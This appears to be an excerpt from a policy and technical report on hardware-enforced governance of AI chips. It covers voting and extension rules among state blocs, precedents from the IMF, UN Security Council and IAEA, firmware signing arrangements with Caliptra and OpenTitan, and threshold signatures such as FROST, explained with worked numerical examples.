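| March | Companies in A and B press their governments to accept C's terms before the 31st. | A and B sign an extension to 30 June. |
| April | Without a deal, governed chips lock in all three blocs. | Chips run under version 7, with the old limit. |
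| May | Each bloc falls back on older chips that lack the mechanism. The bloc with the fewest has the most reason to give way. | Talks continue. C has no concession, and A and B have no lower limit. |
| June | Chips stay locked until all three sign something. | A and B extend version 7 again, to 30 September. |

When no extension is possible, the outcome depends on which bloc can endure a shutdown longest. That may be the bloc with the most ungoverned chips or the one that depends least on AI, but neither advantage has any bearing on which rule is safer. Carrying out C's threat would also hurt C, unless it has found a way around the lock.

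Extension by majority removes C's leverage over the export ban, but it gives C the result it wanted on the training limit, since the old limit stays in place as long as A and B keep extending it. A and B could threaten to stop extending, but that would lock their own chips too. Shorter extensions of one month would keep some pressure on all three blocs without a sudden shutdown, but operators would have to plan for a possible lockout twelve times a year.

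*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) uses the same asymmetry for a different purpose. It proposes that people affected by an AI agent vote, by contributing a special currency, on whether it receives computing power. A signed licence carries out the decision and expires at the end of each voting period. Starting an agent requires more net support than keeping it running, so that small shifts in opinion do not switch it on and off. No amount of support can release computing power without a separate safety certificate. An extension rule for chips has no such check, so old rules can stay in force after the parties learn that they are unsafe. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harms from their scheme because they think voting by contribution is unsuitable for such harms.

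### Signing the old rules in secret

Extension also creates an opportunity to cheat. Suppose that C gives way and all three blocs sign version 8. If one signature is enough for an extension, C can secretly extend version 7 and keep it on chips in some of its data centres. Those chips cannot detect that version 8 exists, because they receive only a valid extension of version 7.

Raising the number of signatures needed for an extension increases the number of parties that must cheat by signing both an update and an extension. With *n* approvers, if an update needs *k* signatures and an extension needs *e*, at least *k* + *e* − *n* parties must sign both. Under a 5-of-7 rule for updates and a 4-of-7 rule for extensions, two cheats are enough if the two parties that opposed the update also sign the extension. If updates need all seven signatures, there are no opponents to help, so four parties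 must cheat.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could report which version they run and be unable to return to version 7 once they have installed version 8. Chips that a government falsely reported missing would escape this check.

The other remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which adds a sequential number or a time stamp to everything it signs. The processor keeps a record of its signatures and will not sign an update and an extension that conflict. The numbers would help even if this check failed. If C's last public signature was number 41 and its next is number 43, the other blocs know that number 42 exists and can demand to see it.

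Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The device would sit in the territory of the state it is meant to restrain, and a state that extracted the key could sign anything with any serial number. The other blocs would also need proof that C had no other copy of the key from before it was loaded into the device.

### What still runs when the rules expire

A lockout does less harm if chips fall back on the baseline of permitted uses, which the flexHEG reports call a baseline ruleset. According to Petrie and colleagues, one kind of use that might qualify is anything run on a small enough cluster, provided the chips can confirm that the cluster's outside connections are too slow for it to join a larger one. Restricting such small clusters would achieve little, since criminals can always get some ungoverned chips.

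Authorities could also sign particular workloads as permanently safe, such as running a certain AI model with certain safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. Most chips that only run finished models might then never need a licence, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models. Who signs these approvals matters, because a state that could approve its own workloads could escape the shared rules. An approval that nobody can withdraw is also risky, since people may discover what a model can do only long after its release.

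Aarne and Petrie think that if the baseline let most uses outside research and development continue during a deadlock, an expired ruleset would not be a disaster and the parties might not need extensions at all. States might also accept a *k*-of-*n* rule without a veto, because an outvoted state could fall back on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy the major states, which would not accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

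If the baseline is generous enough, the parties could accept a deadlock. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which the veto covers chips for research and development, while chips for running existing models, especially in critical systems, stay on the baseline. Frontier research would then continue only while every major party consented, which some people might think right for a technology that could endanger everyone. A government with a large lead in AI would probably see this as letting its rivals stop its research whenever they liked.

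The obstacles to a baseline are mostly technical. Nobody can force owners to repair a flaw in the baseline, because it has to work without anyone's permission. Petrie and Aarne add that the level is hard to set, since a high baseline leaves little for the shared rules to govern and a very low one gives owners little protection. Aarne and Petrie consider baselines too difficult for the first generation of flexHEG devices, so the earliest agreements would need an extension rule.

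### Limits on what later signers may do

Parties who fear losing future votes might prefer to restrict what those votes can change. Dalrymple would let an update permanently narrow the set of policies that later updates may adopt, so that governments could credibly promise never to use the chips for certain purposes. Such limits could make these parties more willing to accept a voting rule without vetoes.

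The simplest limit is the ratchet, which allows rules only to loosen. This reverses the effect of the veto, because a veto can then only keep rules strict. If chips start with strict rules and every change needs unanimity, the most worried approver sets the pace of loosening, and nobody can gain by waiting. A ratchet also prevents the parties from adding new kinds of control later, such as licences.

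If states adopted a ratchet after a serious AI incident, almost all the world's existing chips would still be unrestricted. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the new, restricted chips could go first to data centres that only run approved models, while states paused frontier research. Research would move to the new chips later, as the approvers added exceptions for safe work. The parties could also add control over how models are used, because research chips could withhold advanced models from any device whose firmware lacked the newer safeguards. The main weakness, which older chips without the mechanism share, is that better algorithms might eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous.

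### How votes work at the IMF, the Security Council and the IAEA

States already share power through weighted votes and vetoes, and their record suggests how a chip agreement might work. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives members votes roughly in proportion to their quotas, the sums they subscribe. According to the IMF, changing quotas takes an 85% majority, so a member with more than 15% of the votes can block a change, just as *n* − *k* + 1 of *n* keyholders can block an action that needs *k* of them. Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* puts the United States' share at 16.49%, which is enough to block a change alone.

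In 2023 the IMF agreed to raise quotas by half, but the increase takes effect only when enough members formally consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). The United States has 17.42%, so its consent alone would have raised the total to about 90%.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American government was committed to getting the increase through Congress, but a spending bill passed in March 2026 left it out, as Lawder reported. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would have authorised the country's IMF governor to consent. The IMF's 2010 reforms had faced a similar delay. In 2015 they were still waiting for American approval, which by law requires specific authorisation from Congress, although most IMF members had given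 theirs (Congressional Research Service, 2015). They took effect in January 2016, five years after the IMF had agreed them.

The IMF also has something like the extension rule in flexHEG. Its Board of Governors, which represents all the members, allowed the smaller Executive Board to move the deadline for consent to quota increases. The Executive Board did this four times in a row, and in May 2026 it set a new date of 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*. But the old quotas never expire, so the IMF can carry on for years without a decision.

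The United Nations Security Council has 15 members. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from the five permanent members, which are Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Seven members can also block a decision by withholding their votes, since only eight would be left. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to stop it can abstain. If a chip update needs every party's signature, no party can abstain in this way, because a missing signature blocks the update whatever the reason. A government that would abstain on the Council would have to either endorse the update or block it. Designers could add a signed "no objection" message that counted towards the quorum but not as support, though the chip would treat it the same as an approval.

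The Council has also tried something close to an expiry date, in its 2015 decision to lift sanctions on Iran. The sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would restore the sanctions instead of preventing them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called their return invalid, and neither accepted a duty to apply them.

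The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has a Board of Governors with 35 members, none of whom has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, but the budget needs two-thirds. In June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. The Board could report the matter to the Security Council, but it could not shut down Iran's centrifuges itself.

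| Body and decision | To pass | Who can block alone | What the vote does by itself | What a deadlock leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, quota increase | 85% of votes | The United States | Nothing until members consent and pay | The old quotas |
| Security Council, substantive decision | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | Each permanent member | Creates duties that states then carry out, or do not | The existing position, unless the Council has set it to lapse |
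| IAEA Board, finding of a breach | Majority of those voting | Nobody | Records a breach and allows a report to the Council | The existing safeguards duties |
| flexHEG, rule change by unanimous approvers | All approvers | Each approver | Makes chips accept the update | A lockout or the baseline, unless a smaller group extends |

One IMF decision closely resembles a chip signature. When the Executive Board approved a review of Ethiopia's loan on 1 July 2026, the Fund immediately released about $464 million, according to Ethiopian Business Review. It could do so because it already held the money. In the other cases, governments have to act after the vote, and those that disagree can delay or refuse.

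A chip agreement would remove this slack. Once an update has enough signatures and the old one expires, an owner who disagrees can only stop computing or try to break the chip. States will therefore probably bargain harder over a signing threshold than they did over these bodies' voting rules, and insist on vetoes even though they accepted majority voting at the IAEA.

Approvers would also have far less time. The IMF's 2010 reforms took five years, which would span twenty updates under a three-month lifetime. If an approver needed its legislature's permission for each signature, a single stalled bill could lock every governed chip, even if all the governments supported the new rules. Before the first chip shipped, each approver would therefore need standing legal authority to sign.

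## Dividing signing authority between chipmakers and an oversight body

A group of states can vote for a rule, but only the chip's maker knows the circuits well enough to write the firmware that applies it. Makers also put many kinds of change into one release. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, describes small connected devices whose update mechanism has to fix vulnerabilities, change settings and add functions. On a governed AI chip, fixing vulnerabilities is the maker's job, but the settings may include limits that governments negotiated. A treaty therefore has to specify whose signature a release needs.

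The signer on the treaty side would be an oversight body, an international organisation that holds or coordinates signing authority. It could sign with its own key or collect its members' signatures under their voting rule. Either way, it would still have to settle how to share authority with the chipmaker.

### Four ways to share the signing

In the simplest arrangement, the chipmaker holds the only key and signs what the oversight body tells it to. This needs no new hardware. But the chipmaker could sign something the body never ordered, and the body would find out only afterwards, through attestation.

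The oversight body could instead countersign every release, with chips built to reject firmware that lacks either signature. Neither side could then change the firmware alone, though the maker might hide a change that the body's reviewers miss. Either side could hold up a release by refusing to sign.

Another option is for the maker to sign the firmware and the body to sign a separate rule file, which sets limits such as the largest training run a chip may join. The body can then tighten a limit without waiting for the maker, and the maker can fix bugs without asking the body. But the maker could still release firmware that ignores the file or applies a rule loosely, and the body would need the maker's help to introduce any new kind of rule.

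Finally, the oversight body could hold the only key. The chipmaker would write the firmware and submit it for signature, so it could not ship even a trivial fix by itself. Corrupt staff at the body could sign firmware that the company had never seen, although they would probably need the chipmaker's source code to write a version that worked.

| Arrangement | Who can slip in a change | Who can delay one | Who might answer for damage |
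|---|---|---|---|
| Maker signs on instruction | The maker | The maker | The maker, unless the instruction was at fault |
| Body countersigns every release | Neither alone, unless the maker deceives the reviewers | Either | The maker for defects, the body for wrongful refusals |
| Maker signs firmware, body signs rule file | The maker, with firmware that misreads the rules | The maker for fixes and new kinds of rule, the body for changes to existing limits | Each for its own file |
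| Body alone signs | The body, or a maker that deceives it | The body, or a maker that does not write the code | The body, even for code it did not write |

The last column is only a suggestion, because no treaty has yet assigned this liability. Owners whose chips fail after a bad update would normally sue the maker. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so a maker that had followed the body's orders could not easily recover the damages from the body unless the treaty created a claims procedure.

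The maker's home government is a bigger worry than the maker. Washington could order Nvidia to sign firmware that ignores the shared rules on chips in the United States, and Beijing could order Huawei to do the same in China. If the maker alone signs firmware, with or without a separate rule file, the agreement has little protection against the governments it is supposed to bind.

### Caliptra: two signatures on the same firmware

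Some chips already require two signatures. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a small block inside a larger chip that checks firmware at start-up and holds the keys for attestation. Microsoft established it with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022, and the industry group CHIPS Alliance publishes the specification. Version 2.0, dated July 2025, lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed users. It lists no Nvidia product, although Nvidia contributed to the design.

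The two signers are the vendor, which made the chip, and the owner, typically a cloud company. The vendor's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's shows that the owner has authorised the update. When the chip starts, code in Caliptra's read-only memory does the following:

1. It computes a fingerprint of the vendor's public keys, which arrive with the firmware, and compares it with the one that the factory fused into the chip.
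2. It does the same for the owner's public key, whose fingerprint the owner can add after buying the chip.
3. It rejects any vendor key that the fuses mark as revoked.
4. It checks the vendor's signature and then the owner's.
5. It compares the firmware with the signed fingerprints, and its security version number with a counter in the fuses.

A failure at any step stops the firmware from loading. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for this boot code, explains that the parties sign only a short header. The header contains the fingerprint of a table of contents, which contains the fingerprints of the firmware images. Both signatures therefore cover the same firmware, and neither signer can alter it alone.

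A treaty body could take over the owner's signature, but cloud companies would then lose a protection they helped design. Engineers could prevent this by adding a third signature, but only on new chips, because the code that checks signatures is in read-only memory.

The factory would also have to install the fingerprint of the oversight body's key before sale. If the owner's slot is empty, Caliptra has no fingerprint to check the owner's key against, so it accepts whichever key comes with the firmware. CHIPS Alliance lets each chip's designer decide who may write to the fuses that hold the fingerprint after sale.

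Caliptra's protection is also too narrow for a treaty. It checks its own firmware, but in some chips it only measures and reports the other firmware, so the designers would have to ensure that the oversight body's signature covered the code that enforces the rules. Its threat model excludes attackers who open the package and strip the chip layer by layer, which a state could do to chips on its own soil.

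The version counter stops owners from returning to old firmware, but the design doesn't make installed firmware expire. The dates in the signed header apply only to attestation certificates. CHIPS Alliance requires room for at least 64 steps on the counter and expects vendors to use them sparingly. If each quarterly policy update used one step, 64 steps would last 16 years, but monthly updates would use them up in just over five.

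Caliptra also has something close to a separate rule file. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* describes a signed list of up to 127 approved firmware images for the rest of the chip. When one setting in the list is off, the list needs only the owner's signature and not the vendor's, just as a rule file would need only the body's. But the list approves whole images and contains no limits on computing, so the maker would still have to write firmware that reads such limits. Each entry also has a setting that makes Caliptra skip the fingerprint check for that image, so a reviewer who overlooked it could approve an entry that admits any file.

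### OpenTitan: a signature for each layer

OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, splits firmware signing between the maker and the owner. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the maker signs an extension to the boot code, and the owner signs the bootloader and operating software that run after it. The owner has separate keys for signing code, releasing the chip and endorsing the next owner.

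To transfer a chip, the owner signs a command that unlocks it, and the new owner supplies public keys, which either the old owner or the maker endorses with a signature. The chip then erases the old owner's code and data, but keeps the old public keys until the new owner's software has started successfully, in case the new keys are faulty. The maker can endorse a new owner for an unlocked chip but cannot unlock one that somebody owns. If a treaty body owned the chip, the maker could not use this procedure to transfer it to anyone else.

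The maker could still release a version of its layer that skips the check of the owner's signature, because that layer runs first and contains the checking code. OpenTitan also allows a fixed owner, with transfers disabled, but this would not protect a treaty body from the maker. That configuration stores the owner's public keys in the maker's layer, and the maker could replace them in its next release. Caliptra's arrangement is safer against a dishonest maker because both parties sign the same firmware.

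Replacing the treaty body would also be slow. Each unlock command contains a random number specific to one chip and one owner, so moving a million chips to a successor would take a million signed commands.

The oversight body may need more than one key because some chip designs check two kinds of signature. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* requires an elliptic-curve signature and one that should withstand quantum computers, and Caliptra can require a similar pair. Shared custody would have to work for both kinds of key.

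### Patching a serious flaw

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed message makes the guarantee processor stop counting the computation in a training run. Anyone who knows the trick can exceed the treaty limit. Assume the chipmaker takes seven days to write and test a fix, the oversight body takes five to review it and two to sign it, and operators take seven to install it.

| Arrangement | Who reviews the patch | Days until chips are safe | Can a rule change hide in it? |
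|---|---|---|---|
| Maker signs on instruction | The maker's own engineers | 14 | Easily |
| Body countersigns | The maker, then the body | 21 | Only if reviewers miss it |
| Separate rule file | The maker's own engineers | 14, and the body can sign a temporary rule on day 2 | Easily, in the firmware |
| Body alone signs | The maker, then the body | 21 | If reviewers miss it or the body's staff add it |

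Who learns about the flaw during the extra week matters more than the delay itself. If reviewers from several governments see the patch before release, each government learns how to unlock its own chips while every chip is still vulnerable. A separate rule file reduces this danger, because the body could ban large training runs on the affected chips without explaining why. Countersigning would need a small review team that works in strict secrecy and cannot contact its members' governments until the patch is released.

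A patch that appears only to fix how chips count their work might also round each chip's total down, letting a large cluster do more work than the treaty allows. To catch this, reviewers would rebuild the firmware from its source code and check that their copy had the same fingerprint as the file awaiting signature. They would then run forbidden workloads on the old and new versions and compare the results. Caliptra's table of contents helps a little by identifying the source code version behind each image, but only a rebuild can prove that the two match.

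Some owners will prefer to keep the flawed firmware after a patch is released. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) recommends that the maker fix the flaw, tell owners to update, and raise the version counter so that updated chips cannot return to the faulty release. The paper warns that a single vulnerable release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners never install the fix, which is another reason for updates to expire.

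The chipmaker could sign emergency patches alone if each patch expired after 14 days unless the oversight body countersigned it. This would make it easier to combine fast fixes with shared control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the most capable models take months to train, so a hidden change that lasted two weeks would not cover a whole run. The maker could evade the limit by issuing one emergency patch after another, so the chip would have to reject a second until the body had countersigned the first. Two weeks is still long enough to steal a model or use one for a banned purpose.

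Caliptra could support part of this scheme. It can install an update without restarting the machine, and it keeps a tamper-evident record of every firmware version it has loaded since power-on. Inspectors could use that record to find chips that had run a bad version, as long as they read it before the owner switched the chips off. An update without a restart fails if the owner's key has changed, so the oversight body could not replace its own key this way.

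### Several makers under one regime

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei each have their own chips and firmware. If each company supported three chip generations and released firmware monthly for each generation, a body that countersigned everything would review 144 releases a year, or more than one every two working days. It could not properly examine large releases at that pace.

A shared rule file would avoid most of the work, but each maker's firmware would have to interpret it identically. If one company counted training computation more leniently than the others, buyers would favour its chips for the advantage this gave them. The body would need a common set of test workloads that every maker had to pass.

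A better option is for all makers to use the same small block of enforcement code, which the body reviews once and countersigns. Each maker could then update the rest of its firmware alone. There is a precedent in Caliptra, whose reference code CHIPS Alliance intends chip companies to adopt without modification. The body could rely on what the common block measured directly, such as data entering and leaving the chip, but rules based on the chip's own internal counters would still depend on the maker's honesty.

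Caliptra also shows that competitors can agree on shared security code. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone may contribute to the design or build it into a chip, but a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so any two of them can block a decision. Huawei could use the published code, but it has no vote, and China would be very unlikely to accept a treaty standard that four American companies could change.

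These chipmakers have accepted outside signatures when the signer is a customer. CHIPS Alliance describes control over which old firmware versions may run as critical for the largest cloud operators. A government signature would raise different concerns. Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches and denies that its chips contain backdoors. Caliptra lets owners approve updates to their own machines. A treaty body would be approving updates to machines it doesn't own, so chipmakers would be asking customers to accept a restriction rather than selling them a safeguard.

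### Source code and trade secrets

The oversight body's countersignature gives little assurance unless the body can read the firmware it signs. But firmware reveals how a maker's hardware works, and the reviewers would come from countries with rival chip industries. Aarne and Petrie write that existing security functions are often so closely tied to a maker's other proprietary systems that governments could not easily require another company to copy them. They also think commercial designs are often less secure than they need to be, because makers rush to release new chips and buyers are poorly equipped to judge their security.

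Britain has tried to review a foreign maker's code without making it public. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance examined its network equipment and source code. In 2018 and 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because engineers could not reliably rebuild the software in use from the source code they had read. A chip treaty would need makers to prove that their software can be rebuilt from its source code before reviewers read that code.

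Publishing the enforcement code would solve the secrecy problem for the most sensitive part. Aarne and Petrie suggest Caliptra and OpenTitan as possible starting points, and think governments or philanthropists could easily increase funding for such projects. Public code can still contain a subtle weakness, and they cite suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened a random-number generator in a US standard. To make such weaknesses harder to hide, they want an international review in which the designers justify every choice, and they expect the most suspicious states to insist on a completely new joint design.

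States that don't trust each other's code could put two guarantee processors in every device, one from each bloc, and make the device lock if their outputs differ. A hidden change would then have no effect unless both blocs made it, and neither would have to show the other its code. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that the security hardware's share of the cost might rise from 5% to 10%. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, although each could supply one of two nested enclosures. An emergency patch that changed one processor's output would also lock the device until the other bloc installed a matching patch.

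### Which body could do the signing

No international organisation signs chip firmware today, and the leading proposals give their agencies other work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, has drafted a treaty with an agency called the ISIA. The agency's role in chip production is described in notes on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two of MIRI's leaders. It monitors the factories that make high-bandwidth memory and processor dies, as well as the later stages of packaging, testing and server assembly. Parties could sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders. The agency has no role in firmware in these notes, but inspectors at those factories would be well placed to check that each chip left with the right public keys.

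Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny advanced chips to countries that do not comply with its safeguards. Chips might eventually include "multiparty control", under which a training run starts only after every party has approved it cryptographically. This would give each party a veto over individual runs, but chipmakers would still sign the firmware that checks for the approvals. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese anger at export controls and fears of espionage. Huawei's chips would then be outside the system. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

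China proposed its own international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as the headquarters. It presented the body as a forum for cooperation on AI, with particular attention to developing countries, and did not propose giving it control over chips. Washington would be unlikely to let a body based in Shanghai sign Nvidia's firmware, and Beijing would be just as unlikely to let Belfield's group of allies sign Huawei's.

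Countries without chipmakers have their own reasons to want a neutral body. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, calls for a multilateral institution with functions similar to the IAEA's, supported by attestation on the chips. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Most states therefore have no chipmaker to instruct and few chips to inspect, so they could influence the rules only through the body.

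Aarne and Petrie expect a new international body to start with a quick interim standard based on existing technology. It would then supervise chip production, keep registers of factories, chips and data centres, and define which chips count as relevant to AI. Any body that countersigned firmware would also need a permanent staff of engineers who could read and rebuild that firmware at short notice. Before the body held any key, these engineers could train by rebuilding the makers' public releases and publishing the fingerprints for chip owners to compare with their own.

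## Generating and using a key that no party holds whole

An oversight body needs a way to show a chip that enough of its members agreed. Each member could have its own private key, and the chip would count their signatures. Alternatively, the members could each hold a portion of one private key, called a key share, and sign together without ever assembling the key. The chip would then check one ordinary-looking signature, called a threshold signature, against one public key.

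### A list of signatures or one joint signature

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for a chip that counts valid signatures from a list. The chip needs only one signature-checking circuit, which it uses *k* times, so checking a list takes hardly any more silicon than checking a threshold signature. The compact checker Petrie describes could work with either method.

The pseudocode is a sketch that designers would have to tighten. Its signatures cover only the firmware's fingerprint, so someone could present a state's approval for a test as approval for release. The signed message should therefore also include the type of decision, the version number and expiry date. Invalid signatures don't count towards *k* but take time to check, so the chip should also limit how many it will examine.

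A list takes up more space. These are the sizes for a 5-of-7 rule, using ECDSA and ML-DSA-87, the largest version of a newer scheme that should withstand quantum computers:

| Scheme | Seven public keys | Five signatures | One threshold key and signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on the P-256 curve | 231 bytes | 320 bytes | 97 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 18,144 bytes | 23,135 bytes | 7,219 bytes |

For policy updates the difference hardly matters, because firmware files are often far larger than this. The chip doesn't need to store seven keys permanently, because it can store one fingerprint of the whole list and read the keys from the update file, as Caliptra does with its vendor keys.

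Licences for an embedded off-switch are harder to sign because there are so many. Under Petrie's assumptions, a million chips would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Under a list, five states would each have to sign at that rate, and every block would check five signatures. Under a threshold scheme, each block would check only one, but the states' machines would have to exchange messages for every licence.

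Either group could avoid most of the work with a hash tree, which reduces many items to a single fingerprint. The states would sign one fingerprint covering a billion nonces, and each block would receive that signature along with 960 bytes of proof that its own nonce was included.

### Evidence, secrecy and changes of membership

If each update carries a list of separate signatures, inspectors can see which states' keys signed a rogue one. Suppose they find chips running firmware that the members never approved. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the firmware would carry five named signatures, and those five states could only claim that someone stole their keys. A threshold signature would show that five of the seven took part, but it would be equally consistent with all 21 possible groups of five, so every state could deny involvement.

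The members could keep a separate record of who approved the official updates by having each state use its own identity key to sign the messages it sends during joint signing. But states conspiring to make a secret update would not keep this record.

Proving that a state did not sign is harder. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the state's private key. A group of states can sometimes manage without such evidence. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three states can block an update by refusing to sign, so three that trust each other and know they did not sign can be sure that no secret update exists. This works for both methods.

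Some governments might prefer a threshold signature because it would let a small state support a rule that its powerful neighbour opposed without the published signature revealing this. Its co-signers would still know, because they need to know who is taking part to compute the signature. Under a unanimity rule the signature cannot conceal who signed, since everyone must sign.

Threshold signatures have a clearer advantage when membership changes. A list of members' public keys has to be updated on every chip, and a chip that has not installed the update still accepts a former member's signature. With a threshold key, the remaining members can issue new shares of the same private key, which is called resharing, and the public key on the chips stays the same. This matters most for Petrie's off-switch, whose public keys are built into the circuit. A list of seven states' keys in that circuit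 would fix the membership for the chip's life.

### Splitting a number into shares

Most threshold signatures start from a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share a secret number, such as 3, one draws a random sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at that height, such as 3 + 2*x*. Party 1 gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 5, party 2 gets the height at *x* = 2, which is 7, and party 3 gets the height at *x* = 3, which is 9.

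Any two parties can recover the secret by drawing a line through their points, which crosses the vertical axis at 3. One party alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through its point can cross the axis at any height. A rule that requires three parties uses a parabola instead, which takes three points to determine. In general, a *k*-of-*n* rule uses a polynomial with *k* coefficients.

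Parties 1 and 3 can calculate the crossing point. On an ordinary graph it is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3. Real systems use only whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. With the small prime 11, the multiplier 1.5, or 3/2, becomes 7, because 2 × 7 = 14 leaves a remainder of 3. The multiplier −0.5, or −1/2, becomes 5, because 2 × 5 = 10, which is one less than 11. The sum is then 7 × 5 + 5 × 9 = 80, which also leaves a remainder of 3.

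Whoever draws the line, called the dealer, knows the secret, so the other parties have to trust the dealer to choose a random line, keep it confidential and delete it afterwards. A state acting as dealer could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy.

### Making a key without a dealer

In distributed key generation, every party acts as a dealer for a secret of its own. The joint private key is the sum of these secrets, but nobody ever calculates it.

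In this example, the public value for each secret number is the remainder when 2 raised to that number is divided by 23. It corresponds to *d*·*G* on an elliptic curve. These remainders repeat every 11 steps, since 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, so secret numbers are reduced to their remainders after division by 11. With numbers this small, unlike those used in practice, anyone could work backwards from a public value to the secret.

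Three parties want a 2-of-3 key:

1. Each party privately picks a random line. Party 1 picks 3 + 5*x*, party 2 picks 7 + 2*x* and party 3 picks 4 + 6*x*.
2. Each publishes the public counterparts of its line's two numbers. Party 1, for example, publishes 2³ = 8 and 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
3. Each privately sends every other party the height of its line at that party's number.
4. Each recipient checks what it receives against the published values.
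5. Each adds the heights it has received to the one from its own line. The total is its key share.

| Line | Published values | Height for party 1 | Height for party 2 | Height for party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1: 3 + 5*x* | 8 and 9 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Party 2: 7 + 2*x* | 13 and 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Party 3: 4 + 6*x* | 16 and 18 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total (key share) | | 5 | 7 | 9 |

To check the height of 2 that it received from party 1, party 2 computes 2² = 4. It then combines party 1's published values as 8 × 9² = 648, which also leaves 4 when divided by 23, so the height is genuine. If the two results differed, party 2 would complain, alerting the others to the problem.

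The three secrets add up to 3 + 7 + 4 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, so the joint private key is 3. No party has seen this key, but everyone can calculate the public key by multiplying together the first value each party published. The product 8 × 13 × 16 = 1,664 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, which matches 2³. The factory would put this 8 into the chips.

### Signing with FROST

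FROST is the best-documented way to sign with such shares. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it for an internet research group in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. The document is informational, not an internet standard. It covers signing and leaves distributed key generation to other protocols.

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which are simpler than ECDSA signatures. A lone signer with private key *s* picks a fresh random nonce *r* and publishes its public counterpart *R*. The signer hashes *R*, the public key and the message together to get a number *c*, called the challenge, and computes *z* = *r* + *c* × *s*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*). Because this formula only adds the secrets, several parties can each compute a piece and add up the results.

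Suppose that parties 1 and 3 sign. In a simplified version with one nonce each, the steps are:

1. Party 1 picks the nonce 4 and publishes 2⁴ = 16. Party 3 picks 9 and publishes 2⁹ = 512, which leaves 6.
2. Both multiply the published values. 16 × 6 = 96 leaves 4, so *R* = 4.
3. Both hash *R*, the public key and the message. Say that the challenge is 6.
4. Each party adds its nonce to the challenge times its multiplier times its share. Party 1 gets 4 + 6 × 7 × 5 = 214, which leaves 5. Party 3 gets 9 + 6 × 5 × 9 = 279, which leaves 4.
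5. A coordinator adds these answers, so *z* = 9.

The signature is (4, 9). To verify it, a chip checks that 2 to the power *z* equals *R* times the public key to the power *c*. The left side, 2⁹, leaves a remainder of 6. On the right, 8⁶ leaves 13, and 4 × 13 = 52 also leaves 6. The chip needs no information about the shares, and a single signer with private key 3 and nonce 13 would have produced the same signature.

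Using one nonce per party is not safe when signers work on several messages at once, because each party's answers can be added together. If party 1 answers challenge 6 with nonce 4 and challenge 2 with nonce 1, its answers add up to the answer it would have given to challenge 8 with nonce 5. A dishonest party 3 could therefore open many signing sessions at once, wait for party 1's published values, and choose its own values so that the challenges add up to the one it needs. It could then use party 1's answers to forge a signature on a message party 1 never saw.

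FROST prevents this by giving each signer two nonces, a hiding nonce and a binding nonce. Each signer hashes the message, the public key and everyone's published values to get a factor, multiplies the binding nonce by that factor, and adds the hiding nonce to get its effective nonce. If party 3 alters any of its published values to steer the challenge, party 1's effective nonce also changes, and so do the numbers party 3 was trying to match.

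Signers must also never use a nonce twice. If party 1 used the nonce 4 for both challenges 6 and 2, its answers would be 5 and 8. Anyone who saw both could subtract them, cancel the nonce and find that party 1's share is 5. Connolly and colleagues therefore mix 32 fresh random bytes with the signer's share to make each nonce. They rule out the common practice of calculating the nonce from the message, because in joint signing it lets other parties recover the key. A state that restored a signing device from a backup could repeat old nonces by accident, so backups should never include unused nonces.

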